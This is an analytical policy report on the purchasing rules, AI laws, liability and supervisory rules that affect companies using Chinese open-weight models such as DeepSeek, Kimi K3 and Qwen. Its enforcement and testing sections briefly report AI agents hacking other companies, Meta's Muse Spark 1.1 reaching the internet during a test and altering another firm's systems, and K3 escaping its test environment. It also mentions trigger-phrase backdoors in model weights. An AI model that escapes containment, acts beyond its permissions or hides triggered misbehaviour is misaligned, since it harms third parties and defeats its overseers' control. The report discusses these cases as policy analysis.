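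- A model that began elsewhere but learned partly from a DeepSeek model's answers is harder to classify. It contains none of DeepSeek's weights, though its developer did use DeepSeek to make it.
- Software that programmers wrote with help from a DeepSeek coding assistant fits the words quite well. But if the assistant ran on American machines, it is hard to see which of DHS's concerns would apply to the finished software.
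- An American model may run on DeepSeek's code. DeepSeek has published free software libraries that make large models run faster, and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can use several of them. A literal reading of "implementations" might include these libraries.

DHS probably did not intend the last two. But a contractor's lawyer can't be sure of that, so the cautious choice is to keep anything connected with DeepSeek away from federal work. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking third-party products as a major challenge, so agencies may struggle to enforce even the narrow reading.

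According to Bot Mutiny, the order's duty to stop buying covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the phrase about third parties applies only to the duty to remove. Under a strict reading, an agency could buy a new product built on a DeepSeek derivative but would then have to remove it at once. Nobody would want that result, so most purchasing officers will probably treat both duties as covering the same products.

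### How the duty reaches a contractor

The order is addressed to agencies but reaches their suppliers through a standard contract clause, 52.204-30 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal rulebook for purchasing. According to the National Law Review, the council published its procedures in August 2021, and in October 2023 the officials who maintain the FAR issued an interim rule on carrying out these orders.

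According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a contractor may not provide a forbidden product to the government or use one "as part of its performance of the contract". Under the clause, DHS orders apply to civilian contracts and Pentagon orders apply to defence contracts. A company that works only for the Pentagon therefore doesn't have to follow the DeepSeek order under this clause, though the 2026 defence act has its own ban.

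Before bidding, a company must search SAM.gov for the phrase "FASCSA order" (an abbreviation of the Act's name). Under a companion clause, its bid counts as a statement that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and is not offering anything forbidden, unless it discloses otherwise. After winning the contract, it must repeat the search at least every three months. If it finds a new order that could affect its supply chain, it must make another reasonable inquiry into whether it has supplied or used a forbidden product. The inquiry covers only information the company already has and does not require an audit.

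If the company finds a forbidden product, it has three business days to tell the government which product and supplier are involved and what it has done to reduce the risk. It then has ten more business days to explain how it tried to keep such products out and what it will change.

If an order comes out after the government has invited bids, a contractor must report the product but can keep using it until the contracting officer adds the order to the solicitation or the contract. This partly makes up for the lack of notice, but perhaps not by much, since the agency has to remove the product from its own systems whatever the contract allows.

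The contractor must also put most of the clause into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software, and each subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. The exception is the quarterly search, which only the main contractor must do. This works as long as each company has a contract with its supplier. But a company that downloads a model from Hugging Face has only a standard licence, to which it can't add a clause, so nobody further up the supply chain has a duty to tell it where the model came from.

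In 2025 the government began to rewrite the FAR, and many newer contracts contain a clause, 52.240-91, that combines several such bans. A contractor therefore has to check the wording in each of its contracts.

The words "as part of its performance of the contract" leave much internal use unrestricted. A contractor's personnel department could use a DeepSeek model to sort job applications, but an engineer could not use it to write code that a civilian agency had ordered. But many companies give all their staff one AI assistant, so banning DeepSeek everywhere may be cheaper than keeping it out of federal projects only.

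### A vendor with one federal customer

Suppose a software company sells a tool that summarises loan files. Banks pay it $18m a year for the tool, and the Department of Agriculture pays $2m a year under a contract signed in March 2026. The tool depends on LoanReader, a model the company licenses from a startup. The startup made LoanReader by further training a DeepSeek model, though nothing in the name indicates this.

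The vendor last searched SAM.gov on 1 October. If DeepSeek's entry appeared there on 20 October, the vendor might not see it until its next search, due by 1 January 2027. It would then check its own records. If the startup's technical notes mention DeepSeek, the vendor has three business days to report. If nothing in the records mentions DeepSeek, the vendor has nothing to report and has probably complied with the clause.

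The vendor could also ask the startup directly. This would be sensible, but the clause gives the vendor little reason to do it, because the required inquiry covers only information the vendor already has. If the startup answers "DeepSeek", the vendor has to report a product that it could otherwise have kept selling. However, under the False Claims Act, a company that deliberately avoids learning the truth before asking the government for money can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor with no reason for suspicion may still decide not to ask, so many derivatives will probably go unreported. The startup should already know which model it used, but if the vendor had no federal customers when it licensed LoanReader, the licence may not contain the clause, and the startup may not know that the government uses the tool.

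Suppose the vendor does find out, and the department has to remove the tool. The vendor could make a second version for the government with a different model inside. If that version costs $0.3m a year to maintain, and LoanReader saves only $0.2m a year compared with an American model, it is cheaper to replace LoanReader for every customer. The banks would then stop using a DeepSeek derivative because of a rule that doesn't apply to them, perhaps without knowing they had used one. This is spillover, but it comes from the compliance burden of an existing rule, so it only partly supports Ball's idea. The vendor could also replace LoanReader with a Kimi or Qwen model, which would leave the total use of Chinese models unchanged.

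The text leaves several of the vendor's questions open:

- Is LoanReader a product that DeepSeek "produced or provided", in the words of the clause? The startup produced it, so the vendor's duty may depend entirely on DHS's undefined phrase about third parties.
- If the model powers only one optional feature, can the vendor switch that feature off for the department, or is the whole tool still "developed using" DeepSeek?
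- Can the startup cure the problem by training the model further? No amount of extra training would change where it began, and DHS sets no point at which a derivative stops counting.
- If the vendor bids for a second contract before anyone answers these questions, what can it honestly state about its product?

A bigger company could ask the contracting officer these questions, but a small vendor may prefer not to draw attention to itself. Replacing the model would settle all the questions.

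### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The list includes companies that contribute to Chinese programmes combining civilian and military technology, so a company can be on it without making weapons. The Pentagon's June 2026 *Notice of Chinese military companies operating in the United States* includes Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Baidu, which makes the Ernie models.

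Being on the list doesn't by itself make it unlawful to do business with a company, but Congress has attached consequences to it in later laws. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or any company that a listed company controls. This has almost no direct effect on the use of Qwen in America. When a defence contractor downloads Qwen, neither it nor the Pentagon has a contract with Alibaba, so the contractor may use the model internally and, as far as this rule is concerned, even in a product it sells to the Pentagon.

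From 30 June 2027, the bar extends to goods and services that include a listed company's goods or services, even if the Pentagon buys them from another supplier. Congress exempted components, which are items that reach the government as part of a larger item. If a model inside a larger program counts as a component, a supplier could keep selling software that contains Qwen. A supplier that sells access to Qwen itself would have a much weaker case for the exemption, because the model is nearly the whole product. Congress appears to have written the exemption mainly with physical goods in mind, and it is hard to apply to downloaded weights.

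The fixed date should affect new products more than existing ones. A supplier that can replace Qwen in a month has no reason to do so before the spring of 2027, but building on Qwen would be a needless risk for a supplier now designing a product for sale in 2028.

Another law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire lobbyists who also represent listed Chinese military companies. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that defence contractors are struggling with the law's broad definition of lobbying and are unsure how it will work. The law penalises contractors for a business relationship, whatever they sell to the Pentagon, and may lead cautious contractors to avoid listed companies altogether. It does not restrict which AI models contractors run, but a model's licence could create a relationship with a listed company. If Alibaba required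 large hosts of a future version of Qwen to sign an agreement, as K3's licence does, a host with Pentagon contracts would have to consider how that relationship would look to the Pentagon, although the present law would not forbid it.

### The defence acts of 2026 and 2027

Congress's annual defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, restricts DeepSeek more directly than the Pentagon's list does. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, describes a law from that month as targeting the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. The DHS order excludes those systems, so the two measures complement each other.

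Section 1532 of the act requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek, or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, out of its own systems. It also restricts which AI contractors may use in their work on defence contracts. The section's definition of covered AI appears to include models from other developers in China and a few other countries. If so, a defence contractor has to avoid Kimi and Qwen as well as DeepSeek in its work for the Pentagon, wherever the models run. It may still use them for other customers.

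This makes defence work a poor test of Ball's claim. Defence contractors' commercial divisions and contractors that work only for civilian agencies would be better tests, because the rules don't bar either group from using Kimi and Qwen.

The act for 2027 was still pending in early December 2026. Congress could easily use it to widen the restrictions, since it has to pass some version of the act and members can attach measures that would not pass by themselves. A contractor choosing a model this winter can therefore expect some news fairly soon, which is when waiting is most valuable under Bernanke's rule.

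### State bans

Several states acted against DeepSeek long before DHS did. Texas was first, and New York and Virginia followed in February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas had also introduced bills by then. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, banned the DeepSeek application from state-managed devices and networks, citing concerns about surveillance and censorship.

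Such a ban can be narrow. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), for example, covers "the DeepSeek AI application" and any other application DeepSeek developed. State employees and contractors may not use these on equipment the state owns or leases, and nobody may use them over the state's wireless networks. Anyone with such an application on a state device had to delete it by 12 February, the day after the governor signed the order.

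This order does not restrict what a contractor uses on its own laptop at its own office. It also seems not to cover downloaded weights in most cases. If an American company builds a chatbot around DeepSeek's weights, that company developed the application, and the order does not address the model inside. The governor was evidently thinking of the phone app, which sends data to China. A state agency in Virginia could therefore buy a product that a federal civilian agency would have to remove.

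The early bans affected few companies directly, but they gave compliance officers an easy precedent to cite. They also came within weeks of DeepSeek's rise to fame in January 2025, so it is hard to find a period in which American companies knew about DeepSeek but saw no regulatory risk in using it.

### How quickly the rules could widen

Contractors using Kimi or Qwen mainly need to know whether the government will extend the civilian ban beyond DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, wants it to. His No Adversarial AI Act would remove all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The bill was not yet law the day before the DHS order appeared in the Federal Register, when Moolenaar described what it would do "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

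A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* is much narrower. It would require agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer or a company it owns. The bill doesn't mention products that other companies build on DeepSeek's weights, so DHS has already gone further under a 2018 law.

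DHS could also exclude another developer without waiting for Congress. It would need a recommendation from the council and have to give the developer a chance to respond, but contractors might hear nothing until the order was in force. Two public orders in about a year, after more than six years without one, suggest that officials are now more willing to use the Act. But two orders are too few for a contractor to reliably estimate the chance that Moonshot or Alibaba will be next.

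Challenging an exclusion order in court may not protect a Chinese developer much. The appeals court in Washington would hear the challenge, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that this court relied on a broad reading of the 2018 Act when it upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The ruling also means that an American model can become unusable in government work. Because the case concerned the Pentagon, it should matter most to defence contractors, who have the least freedom to choose a Chinese model instead.

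Agencies can also change contract terms quickly. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared contracts, issued an AI purchasing policy that officials can use in new contracts at once, before formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Rulemaking normally gives a company months to comment on a proposed rule and perhaps migrate to another model. Under a policy like this, the company may first see a new condition in the contract it is about to sign.

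## The text of the rules: duties on all models, and who is liable when the developer is abroad

The purchasing rules name particular Chinese developers, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed general AI laws that apply equally to models from any country. Most of the duties in these laws fall on the developer. A Chinese developer with no assets in the jurisdiction may ignore them, and the effect on its customers depends on whether the law then holds someone in the jurisdiction responsible.

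| Law | Does it cover a Chinese open-weight model? | Who carries the main duties? | What if the developer ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Fines up to $1m per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The developer | Fines up to $1m, then $3m, for large developers only; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
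| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | The same | The developer | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Yes, above about 10²³ operations, with stricter duties from 10²⁵ | The developer, or sometimes a company that builds on the model | Fines up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal or recall |

### Three state laws

The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500m in the previous year. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no exemption for foreign developers or open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as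 deployment. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

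Many Chinese models probably fall below the states' threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, used about 3% of its parameters for any one token. If K3 uses the same share and was trained on 30 trillion tokens (both are guesses), its training took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would face the EU's strictest duties but none of the states'.

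Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticised thresholds of this kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, before Ball joined the government. They noted that OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at coding, though it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They wanted the law to regulate large developers as organisations, whatever the size of their models. That would cover more of the strong models that use little compute, but it depends even more on being able to reach the developer. The threshold will also catch more models with time. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring counted only a handful above it and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

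A developer that ignores these laws may lose very little. The Attorney General can seek the main penalties only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties but faces no fine for neglecting them. Alibaba is far above the $500m threshold for large developers, while Moonshot and DeepSeek may be below it. A state could also collect from Alibaba's American business, but it would struggle to collect from a developer whose assets are all in China, since courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. None of the three laws lets officials recall a model.

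The customers of such a developer are mostly safe too, but one clause could be read to make them liable. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement, naming its owners and contacts, before it deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" there without a current disclosure, and the Act doesn't define that kind of model. On a literal reading, a bank that ran an Alibaba model above the threshold could owe $1,000 a day because Alibaba had not filed. The more natural reading is that only Alibaba could owe the penalty, because the same section requires a filing only from large developers. Even on the literal reading, the bank would owe about $365,000 a year plus Alibaba's unpaid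 share of the office's running costs, which is unlikely to outweigh a saving of several million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same wording.

New York's law may influence banks more through the office that runs it. That office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises many banks and insurers. It must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so a bank's compliance officer could check for a model's developer on a list kept by the bank's own supervisor. A missing name would prove little, because the developer may be too small to have to file. But a compliance officer who gets no credit for the money saved by using a cheaper model might reject it anyway, which would be the kind of spillover Ball's claim requires.

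Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects a similar effect from the published reports and audits, which ordinary buyers do not have to produce but may start to ask for in their contracts. If American developers can provide an audit and Chinese developers can't, a neutral law will have raised costs for the Chinese developers.

A startup that modifies a Chinese frontier model probably doesn't take over these duties. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model, and few startups could afford that. This is not certain, because the definition of a frontier model also counts the computing used in the original training run. The state laws may also change. Crowell & Moring note that in December 2025 the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting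 standard that would override them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's law covers far more models. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarizes the European Commission's guidelines, which define a general-purpose model as one that can produce language, images or video across a broad range of tasks and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A model with about a billion parameters can exceed that threshold, so the law covers nearly every Chinese model a company would consider. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents.

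Developers of open-source models don't have to supply the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Not every open-weight model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Under the guidelines, a licence may require users to credit the developer, but it may not limit the number of users or require a commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so K3 seems not to qualify. Moonshot would then owe the full documentation even if K3 posed no systemic risk. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for access, but it may sell optional services if the model itself stays free. DeepSeek's paid service appears to be one of these.

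Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the European market before 2 August 2025, such as R1 and Kimi K2. K3, which came later, had to comply from its release.

The duties normally stay with the developer, even if it uploads the model to a site run by somebody else. But if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there legally becomes the model's provider and takes on those duties. This could happen with several Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent, whose licence doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. A European software company that used one in this way would breach the licence and have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen, which gives it a strong reason to avoid these models.

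A company that modifies a model can also become a provider, but only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, renting chips for that much computing would cost roughly $6m, far more than most companies spend on adapting a model. A company that exceeds the threshold for a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties that apply to providers of such models. For other models, the new provider only has to document its own changes.

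A developer's secrecy can lower the threshold at which companies that modify its model become providers themselves. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply when a modifier can't be expected to know or estimate how much computing the original model took. For a model without systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about $60,000 of rented computing. Suppose a startup spends 10²³ operations adapting a Chinese model that originally took 3 × 10²⁴. If the developer has published enough for the startup to estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of it, 10²⁴, and the startup is far below. If the developer has published too little, the fixed threshold applies, and the startup becomes a provider because it has spent three times that amount. Secretive American developers cause the same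 problem, so this is a reason to avoid poorly documented models in general.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office gained its main powers on 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally require the developer to comply, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw or recall the model. Refusing to provide information or access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the other duties. The office has said it prefers to begin with informal talks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

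The AI Office has used its powers quickly, though the best-known cases involve American companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported the first inquiries, into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). A European company comparing models this winter therefore has some reason to think that the American ones carry more regulatory risk, at least for now. The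 office also has few people to spare for developers abroad, with only 36 in its model evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

If Moonshot refused to cooperate, the office could still test K3, because anyone can download it. But the office could not produce the documents Moonshot withheld, and it might never collect a fine. Moonshot could obey a withdrawal order by deleting its own copy of K3, but the copies on other companies' machines would remain. The powers that Christoph describes apply to providers, so a bank that had downloaded K3 for its own staff would receive no order. The bank might still prefer to stop using K3 if the Commission had declared it unsafe.

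Some European duties fall on the companies that use AI. Since August 2026, a business that offers a chatbot has had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, whichever model it runs on. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, which include judging whether a person should get a loan, were due at the same time, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. A bank that uses a Chinese model to assess borrowers will then need to understand the model well enough to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in 2025 that rules on how AI is used burden developers indirectly, by "deterring adoption through increased compliance costs for model users". In July 2026, Ball described much the same mechanism as something a government could use on purpose.

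### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

Data-protection authorities acted against DeepSeek much earlier. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In February the South Korean authority had new downloads suspended while it examined how DeepSeek handled data, including transfers abroad without users' consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

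Both actions concerned DeepSeek's own service. An Italian company could keep running R1 on its own machines, or buy access from a European host, because DeepSeek would receive no data from the company. The company would be responsible for the personal data it put into the model.

Data-protection law also covers the weights to some extent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a company deploying someone else's model should check appropriately that the developer did not train it on unlawfully processed data. That is hard to do when the developer won't describe the training data. But neither Italy nor South Korea used this approach against DeepSeek. The two cases are fairly weak evidence for Ball's claim, since a company that moved from the app to a local host would have complied fully and kept the Chinese model.

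### When someone gets hurt

The AI laws mostly punish failures to publish or report. If a model injures somebody, the victim will want compensation from a defendant who can pay, and European and American law differ on who that is.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product has to compensate anyone the product injures, even if the maker was not careless. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. A seller can be liable too if it fails to identify any of these within a month of being asked. None of them can use a contract to avoid this liability.

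If a French company sells a heating controller running a derivative of Qwen, and a bad output from the model starts a fire, the affected family can claim compensation from the French company, as maker of the final product, without proving negligence. The family may also be able to claim from Alibaba as the maker of a defective component. The directive exempts open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but the exemption would protect only the developer, so the French company would still be liable. A company that substantially modifies a finished product and resells it also counts as its maker.

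Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss of personal data files. A bank that loses money because a model misread its loan files can't claim, and neither can its business customers. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same 9 December. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until it does so, so a company selling across Europe may face the old law in one country and the new law in another.

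American law starts from negligence in most cases like these. A victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Victims usually can't recover purely financial losses unless a contract covers them. Anyone who deploys a model owes a duty of care to the people it may foreseeably injure. The model's country of origin doesn't change that duty, but it may affect what reasonable care requires. For example, a hospital that uses a model whose developer has published no safety tests would be wise to run some itself.

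Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that an American vendor built on a Chinese model, and the tool misses a dangerous infection. A jury awards the patient $5m and puts 50% of the fault on the model's developer, 40% on the vendor and 10% on the hospital. In some states, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient loses $2.5m if the developer won't pay. In others, the patient can collect all $5m from the vendor, which would then have to pursue the developer for $2.5m in China, where courts have enforced few American judgments. If such a case has a 1% chance of happening each year, a developer that can't be made to pay costs a vendor in those states an extra $25,000 a year on average, but a small vendor might still worry because a single case could ruin it.

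The seller of a defective product can also be liable without negligence. Many states let a seller that did not make the product out of the case, but several, including Texas and Illinois, keep the seller in if the court has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. Under that rule, the American seller of a physical product made in China can be liable in the manufacturer's place. American courts disagree about when software is a product, so a host or vendor of an AI model can't be sure whether the rule applies.

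An American developer wouldn't always cover the loss either. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability, wherever the developer is, and contracts for closed models often cap it. These terms bind the vendor that accepted them, though not the injured patient. The legal advantage of an American model is therefore greatest when the vendor can negotiate a substantial indemnity from a developer able to pay it.

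### What a bank's supervisor expects

Most regulated companies face these questions in routine examinations rather than in court. American practice on bank models dates to 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which told banks to test purchased models as well as their own and to get evidence from vendors about how they had developed their models. If a vendor didn't disclose enough, the bank was expected to rely more on its own tests and on comparisons with other models. Banks also needed a plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

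In June 2023 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. Under the guidance, a bank should investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate access to information, monitor the supplier's work and prepare for the end of the relationship. The bank remains responsible for whatever the supplier does on its behalf. The regulators say suppliers based abroad need particular attention, because foreign law may limit what the bank can find out or enforce.

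A bank with an account at Moonshot would face all of this directly. If it used K3 through an American host, the host would be the supplier, and the bank could inspect the host's security and enforce their contract. The bank would still have to ask how well the host understood K3. If the bank downloaded the model, it would have hardly any supplier to monitor, so it would have to show through its own testing that K3 was fit for the job. That testing is expensive, but a large bank can do it, and the results may satisfy an examiner better than a vendor's marketing material.

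Regulators can't penalise a bank merely for departing from guidance, but an examiner can criticise its risk management, and a poor rating can delay a merger. Neither document tells banks to avoid Chinese models. An examiner who applied them fairly would ask the same questions about missing documentation and weak contracts whether the model was Chinese or American. Just Security lists warning letters from financial regulators among the further measures that some officials suggested in the summer of 2026. Such a letter could lead examiners to question a model's origin rather than its documentation.

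### The order that would have made hosts liable

In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have made hosts of Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. It would have affected hosts more than any law now in force. Axios reports that officials who wanted to protect innovation blocked it, along with several other proposals against Chinese models. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, have since left.

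The order's effect would have depended on what the guarantee covered. A host can promise to keep its machines secure and to keep customers' data on them, and many already do so within limits. But it can't honestly promise that the weights contain no hidden flaw, because a model could in principle behave well in every test and misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. If the order had required that second promise, it would have effectively banned hosting, because only companies that were reckless or had nothing to lose would have signed. Startups would then have gone to the "sketchier providers" that Ball warned about.

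The drafters would also have had to settle who could claim, and for how much. The president can't normally create a new right to sue by executive order, so the White House would probably have had to restrict hosting under an existing law, such as the one on economic emergencies, and then allow it for companies that accepted the conditions. In the earlier example, a host that earns $3m a year from Chinese models and could lose $60m in a breach stops offering them once the yearly chance of a breach passes 5%. A $12m cap on liability would raise that threshold to 25%. The host's customers would bear the other $48m, and the banks among them would become more cautious. A capped version of the order might therefore have come close to Ball's middle ground, with the large hosts still in the market and regulated enterprises moving away from Chinese models.

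The order would presumably not have applied to a bank running the model on its own machines, since the bank hosts the model for nobody else. It is less clear whether the order would have covered a cloud company that only rents out computers on which a customer installs K3. If that counted as hosting, the cloud company would have had to find out what its customers were running. If it didn't, large companies could have avoided the order by installing the model themselves.

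Without the order, a host and its customer can agree by contract how much of the customer's loss the host will cover. The order would have ended that freedom for Chinese models only, so a host that suffered the same breach through an American model would still have owed no more than its contract provided.

### The framework of August 2026 and the case for testing every model

The White House took a softer line in August 2026, when it agreed a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Companies may submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but according to Axios, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary review could never have dealt with models like K3 and Qwen. He said limits on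 Chinese models were a separate fight over access and purchasing, which was still under negotiation.

The framework therefore adds no regulatory risk for companies that use Chinese open-weight models, but it may add some for those that use closed American models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

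Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that it makes no sense to leave open models out of the review. He opposes a ban on open models, foreign or American, but wants the government to test every highly capable model and keep those that fail off the American market. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason to exempt it from the same tests. He also cites security researchers who say Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

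Just Security makes the same proposal for Chinese models in particular. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Just Security argues that a regime good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones, and that treating only the Chinese models as too risky would be protectionism behind a "smokescreen" of safety.

Developers in China may refuse to take part. Just Security replies that China already makes every developer, foreign or domestic, submit its model to the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public there, so China could hardly call an American test unreasonable. MacCarthy adds that Chinese developers would have a reason to cooperate because they want to sell in America. This is persuasive for Alibaba, which wants American customers for its cloud, but less so for a developer that gives its weights away and earns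 little in America. Once the weights are public, testers can do a lot without the developer's help, as British and American officials did with K3, but they can't test the model before its release. A rule could deal with this by letting any host submit the model and forbidding hosts to offer it until it had passed.

Another objection is that tests of an open model prove little, because a user can remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right, but the developer of a closed model can at least watch for abuse and cut off the abuser, which the publisher of open weights can't do. It would be better to test open models with their safeguards already removed, since some users will run them that way, though more of them would then fail, including American ones.

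The hardest objection is that nobody can recall published weights. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies from using the weights, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large clouds, and American law can reach both. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would not want it. He suggests cooperating with China to deal with developers and users beyond the reach of American law, starting with the AI safety talks planned for September.

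This reply seems too optimistic about stopping terrorists, because a determined group needs only one copy, but it seems right about moving companies away from a model. A bank with K3 on its own disks would stop using it the day the model failed a mandatory test, even though no official could delete the file. Peng's objection even supports this point, since legitimate companies are the ones such a rule would stop.

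Unlike the vague risk that Ball described, mandatory testing would give companies an official result for each model tested. If a Chinese model passed, compliance officers could keep the result on file, and some banks that now avoid such models might start using them. Companies would move away from models that failed, and from untested ones while they waited for a result. If Chinese models did about as well as American ones, the policy could lead regulated companies to use more Chinese models.

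## Warnings, investigations and the dispute over using them

Outside its own purchasing, the federal government has so far given private companies almost no instructions about Chinese models. Officials have drafted and dropped measures, made threats, published warnings and investigated companies by name. This is close to what Ball described, since nearly all of these actions create risk for companies without requiring them to do anything.

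### The plans of 2025

In July 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had considered four measures against Chinese models the year before. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented. One was the order on host liability. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, and in the summer of 2025 it circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about the threat from Chinese developers.

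Of the four, only the draft rules might have required an ordinary company to stop running a model it had already downloaded. The advisory would not have been binding, although Axios' source thought it would have discouraged companies in practice.

Axios writes that an Entity List designation would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That seems too strong for open weights. The list mainly restricts what companies send to a listed party, and a bank that downloads a model's weights sends the developer nothing. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its models. A listing would matter more to a host that signed an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3, because their engineers might exchange technical information that needs a licence. It might also matter to a compliance officer who sees the developer's name on a government list and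 doesn't check what the listing restricts.

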